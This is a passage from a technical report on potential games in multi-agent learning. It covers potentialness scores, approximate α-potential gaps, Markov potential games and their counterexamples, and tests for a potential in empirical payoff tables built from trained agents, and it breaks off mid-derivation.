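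The guarantee for learning is much weaker. Candogan and colleagues prove that if agents take turns making moves that improve their own payoffs, play eventually stays among outcomes where no agent can gain more than α times the number of outcomes by deviating. This is because play that never settles must repeat a cycle of improving moves, and the gains around a cycle average at most α per step. In their worked example, the gains around the only cycle are 6, 4, −8 and 6, so the gap α is 2 and the bound is 8. No deviation in that game gains more than 8, so the bound excludes no outcomes, even though improving play always reaches the game's one equilibrium. With two agents and ten actions each, the bound is 100 times the gap.

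### Average fit and worst-case fit

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves potentialness unchanged, because it is a ratio, but makes the gap ten times larger, so the gap means little until it is compared with the gains at stake. The worked example has nearly the same potentialness as the two-unit coordination game but four times the gap.

| Game | Potentialness | Gap α | Pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
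| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Coordination, a match pays 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | yes |
| Gains of 6, 4, −8 and 6 around the cycle | 0.74 | 2 | yes |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 2 | no |
| Matching pennies with an option to burn 100 | 0.99 | 2 | no |

The last row shows how misleading an average can be. In this version of matching pennies, each agent has a third action, which costs it 100 and cancels the bet. No sensible agent would take it, so the agents are still playing matching pennies and improving moves still cycle forever. But the third action adds many edges with very large gains, and a potential that depends only on how many agents take that action fits those edges almost perfectly. If the action costs $K$, potentialness is $K/(K+\sqrt{2})$, which approaches 1 as $K$ grows. The gap stays at 2 because the original cycle is still there.

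The worst-case gap can be misleading in the opposite direction, because one bad cycle sets it for the whole game, even if that cycle runs through outcomes that trained agents would never reach. A low gap is therefore strong evidence that the game is close to having a common potential, but a high gap is weak evidence that it is far from having one. Potentialness, whether high or low, depends on which actions the analyst included.

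### What potentialness predicted in experiments

Bichler and colleagues tested the score on random games, generating a million for each combination of number of agents and number of actions, with every payoff drawn independently between 0 and 1. The agents learned by online mirror descent, in which each agent repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions that currently give it higher payoffs. They counted a run as converged if, within 2,000 steps, no agent could improve its payoff by more than about one part in a hundred million.

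Their main result is that learning rarely converged in games scoring below 0.4 and mostly converged in games scoring above 0.6. Higher-scoring games were also more likely to have a strict pure equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone ends up worse off. This kind of learning can stably settle only at such an equilibrium. The convergence rates cover only games that have one, so they show that learning reaches an existing equilibrium more easily when the score is higher. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the uniform starting point with 25 random ones per game, but games with similar scores still differed widely in how often learning converged.

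Scores also fell and bunched together as games grew, because of the dimensions of the two parts. A potential can vary in $m^n - 1$ independent ways, while the number of independent ways to violate the exact test is the minimum number of equations given in the previous section. When all agents have the same number of actions, independent random payoffs spread their squared size evenly over these dimensions, so the typical ratio of the two norms is the square root of the ratio of dimensions.

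| Agents | Actions each | Dimensions, potential part | Dimensions, harmonic part | Typical random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 10 | 99 | 81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 10 | 999 | 1,701 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 10 | 99,999 | 350,001 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 80 billion | 0.26 |

A score of 0.5 is unremarkable for two agents, but for ten it would indicate a good deal of common structure. Independent errors in estimated payoffs pull the score towards the values typical of random games. As the number of agents grows, those values keep falling, but the chance that a random game has a pure equilibrium levels off at about 63%.

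The researchers also scored some standard games. The Shapley game, a three-action game in which learners are known to cycle, scored 0.36, and James Jordan's variants of matching pennies scored between 0 and 0.5. Learning did not reach a pure equilibrium in any of these games. It did reach one in the prisoner's dilemma, which scored 1, and in Battle of the Sexes, which they report scored 0.94 and say is not a potential game.

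That last figure, 0.94, doesn't fit the usual form of Battle of the Sexes, in which two agents want to meet but prefer different places. In the common version, if they meet, the agent who gets its preferred place receives 2 and the other receives 1. If they don't meet, both receive 0. Each agent's cross-effect is 3, so the game passes the four-cycle test and scores 1. The version that Candogan and colleagues use, with payoffs of 3 and 2, also passes, with cross-effects of 5. Every version passes if the two agents' payoffs are symmetric, whatever they receive when they fail to meet. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2007 textbook for their payoffs and do not print them. A score of 0.94 is possible only if those payoffs are not symmetric, though the asymmetry could be slight. In a pure coordination game, making one agent's payoffs 14% higher than the other's is enough to produce that score.

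Among the more structured games, auctions and contests, the all-pay auction scored lowest. Every bidder in it pays its bid, but only the highest bidder wins. It has no pure equilibrium when bidders know each other's values, and learning did not converge. First-price auctions, second-price auctions and Tullock contests (where a bidder's share of the prize is proportional to its bid) all scored much higher, and learning converged in them. A finer grid of bids barely changed the scores, although it could change the number of pure equilibria.

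First-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts. The two-bidder case shows why. Suppose the bids are $a_1$ and $a_2$. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the other bidder's bid in a second-price auction. For bidder 1, the first-price payoff minus the second-price payoff is $-\max(a_1, a_2) + a_2$, whether it wins or loses. For bidder 2, it is $-\max(a_1, a_2) + a_1$. Each difference is the same common function plus a dummy term, so changing the payment rule adds a potential game without changing the harmonic part, and the conflict comes from the rule that decides who wins.

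In every auction format tested, potentialness increased with the number of levels each bidder's private value could take, and so with bidders' uncertainty about one another. With two or four levels, the all-pay auction gained a pure equilibrium, which learning could then find. These games had only two bidders and four possible bids.

### Approximation methods from 2026

Computing a distance also produces a nearby potential, and two recent methods extend what can be approximated. In the simulations described earlier, Lakheshar and Rezagholi replaced every agent's reward with an ordinal potential. The algorithm that builds this potential uses the groups of outcomes from their ordinal test and gives every outcome in a group the same value. Groups with no incoming arrows get the value 0. For each later group, the algorithm adds the gain on each incoming arrow to the value of the group the arrow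 comes from, then assigns the largest sum.

Every strict equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium of the altered game, and no new equilibrium uses an action that was strictly dominated, meaning worse than some alternative whatever the other agents did. In 1,000 random games with three agents and four actions each, learning converged in 90.6% of the altered games and 11.8% of the originals. By the end of the runs, agents trained on the altered rewards earned 98.6% as much as agents trained on the original rewards, with both scored on the original rewards. In games with two agents and ten actions, they earned 96.4% as much.

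The main advantage of the ordinal method over a least-squares fit is that it never reverses an agent's preference between two actions. However, it can erase a preference, and a small change in payoffs can determine whether it does. Candogan and colleagues describe two games whose gains around the cycle are 1, 2, θ and 1 in the first and 1, 2, −θ and 1 in the second, where θ is a small positive number. In the first game every move is an improvement, so play never stops. In the second, play always ends at the only equilibrium. If θ is 0.01, the ordinal method gives every outcome of the first game the value 0, but gives the four outcomes of the second game values of 0, 1, 2 and 4. The least-squares fit hardly differs between the two games, but in the first it turns the gain of 0.01 into a loss of about 0.99.

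In *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems*, Chen and Maheshwari (2026) study games with continuous actions in which each agent can evaluate only its own payoff. They search a chosen family of functions, such as quadratic functions of the agents' actions, for the one with the smallest gap. A linear program would need an inequality for each of infinitely many deviations, but they show that if the family has $d$ adjustable parameters, some set of $d+1$ deviations is enough to determine the family's smallest gap. A central search proposes sets of deviations. For each set, the agents jointly fit the parameters, checking the mismatches against their own payoffs and exchanging only their current estimates with neighbours.

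They tested the method on the worked example with gains of 6, 4, −8 and 6, letting agents choose probabilities as continuous actions. The true gap is 2, and their more thorough search found a potential with a gap of 2.07 in 38 seconds. In a network game with three agents, it lowered the gap from the 0.448 given by Rokade and colleagues' formula to 0.369. A network of 50 agents required 1,325 parameters and a search that uses less compute but isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. The best of nine settings lowered the gap from 33.5 to 31.8, and only four improved on the formula. The largest gain available to a typical agent in that game is around 100, so the improved potential can still be wrong by almost a third of that gain.

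A gap found this way is an upper limit on the true gap, since a function outside the family might fit better. Its reliability also depends on how well the search finds the worst deviation, because a potential fitted to one set of deviations can do badly on others. The researchers could check the true gap in the network games only because those games have a formula for it.

### Whether a general pass mark exists

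The marks of 0.4 and 0.6 have some theoretical support in the smallest games. With two agents and two actions each, a game lacks a pure equilibrium only if all four gains around its cycle have the same sign. The harmonic norm is then at least half the norm of the whole flow, so potentialness cannot exceed $\sqrt{3}/(1+\sqrt{3})$, about 0.63. If the signs differ or a gain is zero, the game has a pure equilibrium and potentialness is at least $1/(1+\sqrt{3})$, about 0.37. Games that score above 0.63 therefore always have a pure equilibrium, games that score below 0.37 never do, and in between some do and some don't. The two games that differ by θ are in this middle range, scoring 0.412 and 0.416.

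The guarantee fails with a third action. Matching pennies with an added option to burn money can score arbitrarily close to 1 and still have no pure equilibrium, so no score below 1 ensures that a pure equilibrium exists or that learning converges. A low score doesn't rule out a pure equilibrium either, since most large random games score below 0.4 and have one.

Bichler and colleagues found no common threshold in their auctions either. They mixed each game's potential and harmonic parts in varying proportions and started learning from 100 random points. Learning began to converge at a different potentialness score in each game, when a strict pure equilibrium appeared. The all-pay auction required the highest score. Potentialness is best used to compare games of the same size, with payoffs in comparable units and no irrelevant actions. Within those limits, it predicts average behaviour reasonably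 well.

The gap α allows a firmer test, which compares it with the smallest gain or loss that any unilateral deviation produces. If α is smaller, the candidate potential moves in the right direction on every deviation, so it is an ordinal potential and every sequence of improving moves must end. The two-unit coordination game passes, with a gap of 0.5 and a smallest gain of 1. The worked example also passes, with a gap of 2 and a smallest gain of 4, but matching pennies fails because both are 2. A single near-tie can make a game fail even if play always settles, as in the version with −θ. A game that fails still has the α-approximate equilibrium, and whether that is good enough depends on how large a missed gain the application can tolerate.

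## Games with changing states

Every game so far has ended once each agent has chosen an action. A Markov game continues over a series of steps, and the rewards depend partly on a state, such as the positions of the cars at a junction or the charge left in a battery. At each step the agents observe the state, act simultaneously and collect their rewards. Their actions also help determine the next state, so a potential has to account for an action's effect on all later states as well as on the immediate reward.

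### A potential over whole policies

Write $V_i(s, \pi)$ for agent $i$'s expected return when play starts in state $s$ and the agents follow the policies $\pi$. As Leonardos and colleagues define it, a Markov potential game has a function $\Phi$ such that

$$V_i(s, \pi') - V_i(s, \pi) = \Phi(s, \pi') - \Phi(s, \pi)$$

for every agent $i$, every starting state $s$ and all joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s part.

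This is the definition of an exact potential with policies in place of actions, and its main consequences carry over. For example, Leonardos and colleagues prove that a Markov potential game always has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Their proof starts from policies that maximise $\Phi$, which form an equilibrium. If one agent randomises, its policy can be replaced with a deterministic one that does equally well against the others. Such a policy exists because an agent facing fixed opponents has an ordinary single-agent problem, which has a deterministic optimal policy. The replacement leaves $\Phi$ at its maximum, so the new policies are still an equilibrium. Repeating this step for each agent that randomises gives an equilibrium in which none do.

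The four-cycle test also applies to games with changing states. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that in a Markov potential game, the movers' gains sum to zero around any closed path of policies. The converse also holds, as it does for continuous actions.

Testing one state at a time is easier, but it does not establish whether a Markov game is a Markov potential game. The tests for payoff tables can check whether the game is a stage-wise potential game, meaning that its immediate rewards form a potential game in every state. Neither property implies the other.

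### How actions move the dummy terms

In a stage-wise potential game, each immediate reward is a common function plus a dummy term, $r_i(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + d_i(s,a_{-i})$. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$V_i(s,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t d_i(s_t,a_{-i,t})\right].$$

The first sum is the same for every agent, so it is the natural candidate for $\Phi$. The second sum would be a dummy term if agent $i$ had no influence over it. Agent $i$ can't affect $d_i$ within a step, but its action can change the next state. The new state can change $d_i$ directly, and it can also change what the other agents do, because their policies depend on the state.

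Leonardos and colleagues give an extreme example. Agent 1 receives 2 per step in state 0 and nothing in state 1, and agent 2 receives the reverse. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state flips if their picks differ. Actions don't affect immediate rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. But agent 1 earns more by keeping play in state 0 and agent 2 earns more by moving it to state 1, so over time they play matching pennies. The game has no deterministic equilibrium and therefore can't be a Markov potential game.

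The failure can also occur without conflict over states. In the paper's second example, two agents each choose to stay or leave. The payoffs to agents 1 and 2 are 5 and 2 if both stay, −1 and −2 if only agent 1 stays, −5 and −4 if only agent 2 stays, and 1 and 4 if both leave. Play repeats as long as both stay and otherwise ends. In a single round both cross-effects are 12, so the round has an exact potential. Over the whole game, two agents who always stay collect $5/(1-\gamma)$ and $2/(1-\gamma)$, which raises the cross-effects to 57 and 30 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Because these differ, the whole game has no exact potential. The one-round potential is still an ordinal potential for the whole game, since it rises exactly when the deviating agent gains.

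The failure can also occur when rewards don't depend on the state at all. *Gradient play* uses the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, with the same payoffs at every step and a state that records whether both agents cooperated in the previous step. Play starts in the state that follows mutual cooperation. Agent 1 switches between always defecting and a conditional policy, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Agent 2 switches between the conditional policy and always cooperating.

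| Step | Mover's gain | With $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: always defect → conditional | $(2\gamma-1)/(1-\gamma)$ | 8 |
| Agent 2: conditional → always cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: conditional → always defect | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 |
| Agent 2: always cooperate → conditional | $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 9 |
| Sum | $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 27 |

The second of the four steps is neutral, and the first is a gain only if $\gamma$ exceeds ½, although the paper describes all four as gains. The sum over the four steps is still positive for any positive $\gamma$, so the game has no exact potential. When $\gamma$ is at least ½, the path is also a weak improvement cycle, which rules out an ordinal potential.

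The extra state changes what agents can learn. The one-round potential has a single peak, at mutual defection, but conditional cooperation is also an equilibrium if the agents are patient and the record is accurate enough. In simulations with $\gamma = 0.95$, the agents initially defected after any failure to cooperate and cooperated with a probability of at least 0.6 after mutual cooperation. They reached the cooperative equilibrium in about 77% of runs when the record was wrong 1% of the time and about 48% when it was wrong 10% of the time.

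Testing each state separately can also reject a game that has a long-run potential. In a third example from Leonardos and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies, and at the next step each receives what the other got, scaled up to cancel the discount, so both net zero over the two steps whatever they did. Play then moves to a state that is a potential game, and chance alone determines when it returns to matching pennies. The whole game is a Markov potential game, although matching pennies fails even the ordinal test.

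### Conditions that guarantee a potential

Leonardos and colleagues give two conditions, either of which makes a stage-wise potential game a Markov potential game. The first is that the agents' actions do not affect the transitions between states. Each agent's discounted dummy terms are then beyond its control, and the discounted sum of $\phi$ is a potential. This condition is easy to check, but it excludes most of the problems people use Markov games for. In *Learning in Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Potentials*, Mguni, Wu and colleagues (2021) objected that it removes all planning, since an agent that cannot influence the future only has to play each state well.

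The second condition allows actions to affect the transitions but restricts the dummy terms. For every agent $i$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\nabla_{\pi_i(s)}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t d_i(s_t,a_{-i,t}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s'\right] = c_s \mathbf{1},$$

where $\pi_i(s)$ is the list of probabilities with which agent $i$ takes each action in state $s$, $c_s$ is a number and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. All the entries of the gradient are equal, so shifting probability from one action to another leaves the agent's discounted dummy terms unchanged. This is nearly a restatement of what has to be proved, and checking it directly is about as hard as checking the definition. It holds automatically if each agent's dummy term is a constant. The most familiar case is a team game, in which all agents receive identical rewards.

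*Gradient play* adds a more useful case. Suppose each agent has its own local state, which only its own actions affect, and its policy depends on that local state alone. Suppose also that each reward is a common function plus a term that depends only on the other agents' states and actions. A deviation by agent $i$ then can't reach the others at all, so its dummy terms stay fixed at every later step. The paper applies this to devices that share a wireless channel. Device $i$ has battery level $s_i$ and transmits with power $a_i$, which drains its battery. Its reward is

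$$r_i = \log\left(1 + \frac{h_i a_i}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} h_j a_j}\right) + c\,s_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the strength of its channel and $c$ is the value of a unit of charge. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the reward equals $\log(1 + \sum_j h_j a_j) + c\sum_j s_j$, which is common to all devices, minus the same expression without device $i$. The game therefore has a potential however many devices there are. It would lose this guarantee if the devices could react to one another's battery levels.

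Learning can succeed even when none of these conditions holds, so failing them is weak evidence that learning will cycle. Leonardos and colleagues simulated eight agents choosing among four locations, each of which gives a higher reward when more agents are there. If more than four agents gather in one place, play enters a second state with much lower rewards and stays there until no location has more than two agents. Neither of the two conditions applies, because the agents' actions affect the state and each agent's dummy term depends on where the others are. Independent gradient learning still reached the same equilibrium in every run, with four agents at each of the two best locations in the normal state.

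### The state-transitivity shortcut

Mguni and colleagues proposed a replacement for both conditions that is much easier to check. They call a stage-wise potential game state transitive if

$$r_i(s,a) - r_i(s',a) = \phi(s,a) - \phi(s',a)$$

for every agent, every pair of states and every combination of actions. In words, a change of state alters every agent's reward by the same amount when the actions stay the same. Their theorem stated that such a game has a deterministic equilibrium that one can find by solving a single-agent problem, in which one planner controls all the actions and receives $\phi$ as its reward. That would have been a large simplification, because computing equilibria of general Markov games is intractable.

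State transitivity makes each dummy term independent of the state, but an agent can still influence its dummy terms through the other agents, who may act differently in different states. The prisoner's dilemma with a memory is state transitive because its rewards don't depend on the state, but it has no long-run potential. It is still consistent with the theorem, because a planner maximising $\phi$ would make both agents always defect, which is an equilibrium.

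Fardno and Zahedi (2024), in *Beyond Theorems*, found a game that refutes the theorem. The state and both actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the next state is whatever number agent 1 picks. The rewards are

$$r_1 = s - (s-a_2)^2 - \frac{4}{2-a_2}, \qquad r_2 = s - (s-a_2)^2.$$

The common function is $\phi = s - (s-a_2)^2$. Agent 1's dummy term is $-4/(2-a_2)$ and agent 2's is zero. Neither dummy term depends on the state, so the game is state transitive.

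A planner maximises $\phi$ by setting $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = s$ at every step, because $\phi$ is higher when the state is high and agent 2 matches it. This keeps the state at 1 from the second step onwards, so agent 2 receives 1 per step and agent 1 receives $1 - 0 - 4 = -3$. If agent 1 switches to $a_1 = 0$ while agent 2 continues to match the state, the state falls to 0, agent 2 picks 0, and agent 1 receives $0 - 0 - 2 = -2$. Agent 1 gains 1 per step by deviating, so the planner's solution is not an equilibrium.

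The deviation lowers $\phi$ from 1 to 0 at each step but raises agent 1's dummy term from −4 to −2. Agent 1 can't choose $a_2$, but it chooses the state that agent 2 copies. The game has a deterministic equilibrium, in which agent 1 always picks 0 and agent 2 matches the state, but solving the planner's problem doesn't find it.

The counterexample removes the theoretical guarantee for the learning algorithm that Mguni and colleagues built on the theorem. It does not affect their experimental results, in which the algorithm did better than established methods on navigation and routing tasks. A solution the algorithm finds needs a separate check that no agent can gain by deviating.

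### Markov α-potential games

The gap α can also measure how far a Markov game is from having an exact potential. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines α as for one-shot games, but takes the worst mismatch over every starting state and every unilateral change of policy. The paper proves that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a function that attains the smallest possible gap. As in one-shot games, policies that maximise this function from every starting state form an α-approximate equilibrium.

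Every finite Markov game is a Markov α-potential game for some α, so the label alone doesn't distinguish one game from another. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) shows this with a constant function. If an agent's cost per step is between 0 and 1, no deviation can change its total cost by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a constant function already achieves $\alpha = 1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100. A reported α of 60 would be only slightly better than what a constant function gives, whereas 0.5 would be a strong result.

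As in one-shot games, the gap is at least a quarter of the absolute value of the sum around any four-cycle, so a single cycle gives a lower bound. The table applies this bound, with $\gamma = 0.9$, to the four stage-wise potential games above that have no exact long-run potential.

| Game | Size of one cycle's sum | α is at least | A constant function achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who prefer opposite states | 72 | 18 | 20 |
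| Stay or leave | 27 | 6.75 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a memory | 27 | 6.75 | 30 |
| Fardno and Zahedi's game | 18 | 4.5 | 32.5 |

The last column is the range of one agent's rewards divided by $1-\gamma$. In the first game, the starting state fixes the first reward, so no deviation can change a payoff by more than 18. A constant function is then as good as any other, and the agents have no meaningful common incentive. All four sums are proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so they are zero if the agents care only about the current step and grow without limit as the agents become more patient.

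To find an upper limit on α, Guo and colleagues restrict the candidates to discounted sums of some function $\phi$ of the state and actions. They then minimise $y$ subject to

$$\left| \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (\phi - r_i)(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (\phi - r_i)(s_t,a_t)\right] \right| \le y$$

for every starting state, every agent $i$ and every pair $\pi, \pi'$ that differs only in agent $i$'s policy. The unknowns are $y$ and the value of $\phi$ for each state and combination of actions, and both enter linearly. With ten states and two agents who have ten actions each, there are 1,001 unknowns. But there are infinitely many constraints, one for each possible deviation, which makes this a semi-infinite linear program.

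The true minimum of this program is at least α, because a function outside the restricted family might fit better. But a solver that imposes only finitely many of the constraints can return too low a number, so its output is an upper limit on α only if no omitted deviation is worse than those included. Guo and colleagues solved an example with three agents whose rewards were nearly identical. As the discount factor rose, the computed value grew much more slowly than the limit from their formula for such games.

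Even a small α can make the guarantees for learning uninformative. For gradient learning, Guo and colleagues bound the average regret by a quantity that does not shrink to zero with more training unless α is zero. With two agents, two states, two actions each and $\gamma = 0.9$, one version of the bound levels off at up to about $16{,}000\sqrt{\alpha}$, ignoring a constant factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can gain more than 10, so the bound is informative only when α is below roughly 0.0000004. Etesami obtains a regret bound with a much better dependence on α, which enters as a single added term, when the approximate potential is a discounted sum of some $\phi$. The linear program searches this same family of potentials.

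### Bounds from weak influence on the state

A simpler way to bound α is to measure how much each agent can influence the state. Etesami defines the transition sensitivity $\delta_P$ as the largest share of probability that one agent can move between next states by changing its action. If $\delta_P$ is zero, actions don't affect the transitions, and Leonardos and colleagues' first condition holds.

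For a stage-wise potential game, a small $\delta_P$ implies a small α. Let $D$ be the largest range of any agent's dummy term. The discounted future dummy terms can then differ between two states by at most $D/(1-\gamma)$. Changing one action moves at most a share $\delta_P$ of the probability between them, and the agent can do this at every step, so

$$\alpha \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta_P\, D}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

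In the prisoner's dilemma with a memory, the dummy terms are −1 and −4, so $D$ is 3. If the record is wrong 49% of the time, $\delta_P$ is 0.02 and α is at most 5.4 when $\gamma = 0.9$, compared with 30 for a constant function. If the record is wrong 1% of the time, the formula gives a bound of 265, which is useless because a constant function already gives 30. The formula is worth using only when $\delta_P$ is well below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.11 here.

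Guo and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for Markov congestion games, where agents choose resources in each state and the next state depends on the share of agents using each resource. With $N$ agents, $|S|$ states and $|E|$ resources, they show that

$$\alpha \le \frac{2\zeta\gamma\,|S|\,|E|}{N(1-\gamma)}\,\sup \Psi.$$

Here $\Psi$ is the expected discounted sum of Rosenthal's potential, and $\zeta$ limits how quickly the transition probabilities can change with the shares. The $N$ in the denominator suggests that large congestion games are nearly potential games, since one driver among thousands barely affects the traffic.

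The payoffs in this model also shrink as $N$ grows, because each agent receives $1/N$ times the resource's value. If those values lie between 0 and 1 and each agent uses one resource, no agent can collect more than $1/(N(1-\gamma))$, so a constant function achieves an α of that size. But $\sup\Psi$ can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. When it is, Guo and colleagues' bound is $2\zeta\gamma|S||E|/(1-\gamma)$ times the constant function's α, and the number of agents cancels out. With two states, four resources and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound then improves on a constant function only if $\zeta$ is below about 0.007. One agent's influence on the state falls as $1/N$, but its dummy term contains the rewards of all the other agents, which total about $N$ times its own. A large population is therefore not enough unless the state also responds weakly to the population as a whole.

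### Building the potential into the rewards

A designer who writes the agents' rewards can try to guarantee a potential instead of testing for one. Yan and Liu (2025), in *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for self-driving cars. Each car's reward has the form

$$r_i = \lambda\, r_i^{\text{self}}(s_i,a_i) + \mu \sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij}(s_i,a_i,s_j,a_j),$$

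where the first term depends only on the car's own position and speed, and each $r_{ij}$ depends on a pair of cars. The pair terms have to be symmetric, so that if a near miss costs one car 5 it also costs the other 5. Each car's movement must depend only on its own actions. The proposed potential adds up every car's own term and counts each pair once. If one car deviates and the others' movements don't change, the only terms that change are the ones in that car's reward. Yan and Liu apply the method to three cars that drive straight through an intersection, each choosing a speed of up to 10 metres per second.

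The proof assumes that the other cars' trajectories stay the same when one car deviates. That is true if each car's policy depends only on its own position, as in the wireless example, but it can fail when policies depend on the positions of all the cars, as Yan and Liu allow. Suppose there are no pair terms, car 1 can cross or wait, and car 2 can ignore car 1 or yield whenever car 1 crosses. Suppose yielding lowers car 2's own reward by 1. Car 1 gains the same amount from crossing whatever car 2 does, so its cross-effect is zero. Adopting the yielding policy lowers car 2's reward by 1 if car 1 crosses and by 0 if it waits, so car 2's cross-effect is 1 in size. The four-cycle therefore doesn't sum to zero, and these rewards have no exact potential over such policies.

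The construction is therefore exact for cars that don't respond to each other and at best approximate for cars that do. Giving every car the whole potential as its reward would restore the guarantee, because the cars would then be a team with identical rewards. But it would also make each car's reward weight the others' progress as much as its own, which their owners may not want.

### What can be certified, and at what size

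If a formula shows that the agents don't influence the state, or that they influence only local states that no other agent reacts to, this structural proof covers any number of agents. Team games also qualify at any size.

Without such a formula, the definition looks unmanageable because it covers infinitely many policies. Even checking only the deterministic ones takes a lot of computation. With ten states and two actions per state, each of two agents has 1,024 deterministic policies, and Hino's reduced test still has to check about a million four-cycles, a number that rises to about a trillion with twenty states.

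A game can have no exact potential even if every four-cycle of deterministic policies sums to zero. Suppose play continues only while two agents both stay. Agent 1 receives $1-\gamma$ when both stay, 1 when it alone stays and nothing when it leaves, and agent 2 always receives nothing. If both policies are deterministic, agent 1's discounted total is 1 for staying and 0 for leaving, whatever agent 2 does, so the only four-cycle sums to zero. But if agent 1 stays with probability ½ at each step and $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected total is 0.5 when agent 2 leaves and about 0.09 when agent 2 stays. A four-cycle between this policy and either deterministic one has a sum of about 0.41 in absolute value, so the game has no exact potential when policies can be random.

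When the rewards and transition probabilities are known, testing with randomised policies takes much less computation. In a finite game, each expected return solves a set of linear equations, one per state, so it is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The sum around a four-cycle is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for all policies or non-zero for almost all of them. Checking one four-cycle of randomly drawn policies for each pair of agents, with the remaining agents' policies also random, therefore detects a missing potential with probability one. For two agents with 1,000 states and ten actions each, this means solving four sets of 1,000 equations, which an ordinary computer can do easily. The largest input is the table of up to 100 million transition probabilities. With exact fractions, drawing the action probabilities from a finer grid can make the chance of wrongly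 passing a game as small as required. With ordinary rounding, a sum close to zero is ambiguous because the true value may or may not be zero.

The computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents, as it does for one-shot games. A game with five agents, ten actions per agent and 1,000 states has 500 million rewards and up to 100 billion transition probabilities.

Certifying that α is small is harder than detecting that it isn't zero. Given a candidate $\phi$ and fixed policies for the other agents, agent $i$'s worst deviation can be found by solving two ordinary planning problems, one that maximises the discounted sum of $\phi - r_i$ and one that minimises it. The hard part is searching over everything the other agents might do, because an incomplete search can miss the worst case. Guo and colleagues' computed example has only three agents. In larger games, a guaranteed upper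 limit on α usually has to come from a formula such as the one based on $\delta_P$. These calculations all need the game's transition probabilities, which are often unavailable when agents train in a simulator.

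## Tests on trained agents

When agents are neural networks that learn in a simulator, researchers cannot list the payoff of every policy and usually don't know the transition probabilities. They can still run chosen policies and record the returns, estimate how the returns respond to small changes in the networks' weights, or train another network to act as the potential function. The first approach covers only the policies that were run, the second covers only small changes around the current ones, and the third covers only the deviations checked during training.

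### The empirical game

An empirical game is a payoff table built from simulated play. The tester collects a set of policies for each agent, runs every combination and records each agent's average return. Each row or column of the table is a whole policy, so the four-cycle test and the other table methods apply unchanged. Two agents with 20 policies each need 400 pairings, and Hino's reduced test checks 361 four-cycles. Five agents with 20 policies each need 3.2 million combinations. The entries are averages over sampled episodes, so a small non-zero sum around a four-cycle may be noise.

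A cycle sum that is clearly non-zero rules out an exact potential for the full game, because the full game includes the same policies. A pass applies only to the policies in the table. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma with a memory, a table containing only "always cooperate" and "always defect" passes because neither policy uses the memory. Adding the conditional policy, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation, creates a cycle that sums to 27 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

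The table's gap α is at most the gap of the full game, and adding policies to the table never lowers it. A small gap may therefore grow as more policies are added, but a large one means the full game's gap is also large, barring sampling error. A pass, meaning a small gap, extends to agents that pick one of the listed policies at random before play starts, because their payoffs are averages of table entries. It doesn't extend to policies that make a new random choice at every step, or to networks whose weights lie between those of two listed networks.

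The choice of policies therefore matters a great deal. Networks with random weights tend to act almost at random whatever they observe, so the cycles between them have small sums that sampling error can hide. Repeated runs of one training algorithm may all produce much the same behaviour. Best responses are better candidates because they are deviations that a learning agent would have an incentive to make. Policy-Space Response Oracles, a method that Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, can supply them. It trains approximate best responses to the current mix of policies, adds them to the table, solves the larger table for a new mix and repeats. Kalanther and colleagues explain that its purpose is to approximate an equilibrium, but the policies it adds can also be used in a test.

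Trained policies vary widely in quality, and a few very bad ones can inflate potentialness, as the option to burn money did in matching pennies. *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers* (2026) uses a score for two-agent tables that avoids part of this problem. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$z = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum (D_1 - D_2)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum (D_1^2 + D_2^2)}}\right\},$$

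where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two agents' cross-effects and the sums run over all pairs of actions for each agent. Matching pennies with the option to burn 100 has a potentialness of 0.99 but scores 0 here, because a cost that depends only on an agent's own action cancels out of the cross-effects. The coordination game in which a match pays 1 and 2 scores 0.55, so the score still treats a difference in units as a conflict.

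### Comparing second derivatives

Write $\theta_i$ for the weights of agent $i$'s network and $V_i(\theta)$ for its expected return when all the networks have weights $\theta$. If a potential $\Phi$ exists, the gradient of $V_i$ with respect to $\theta_i$ equals the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to $\theta_i$. Differentiating again with respect to another agent's weights, and using the fact that the order of differentiation doesn't matter for $\Phi$, gives

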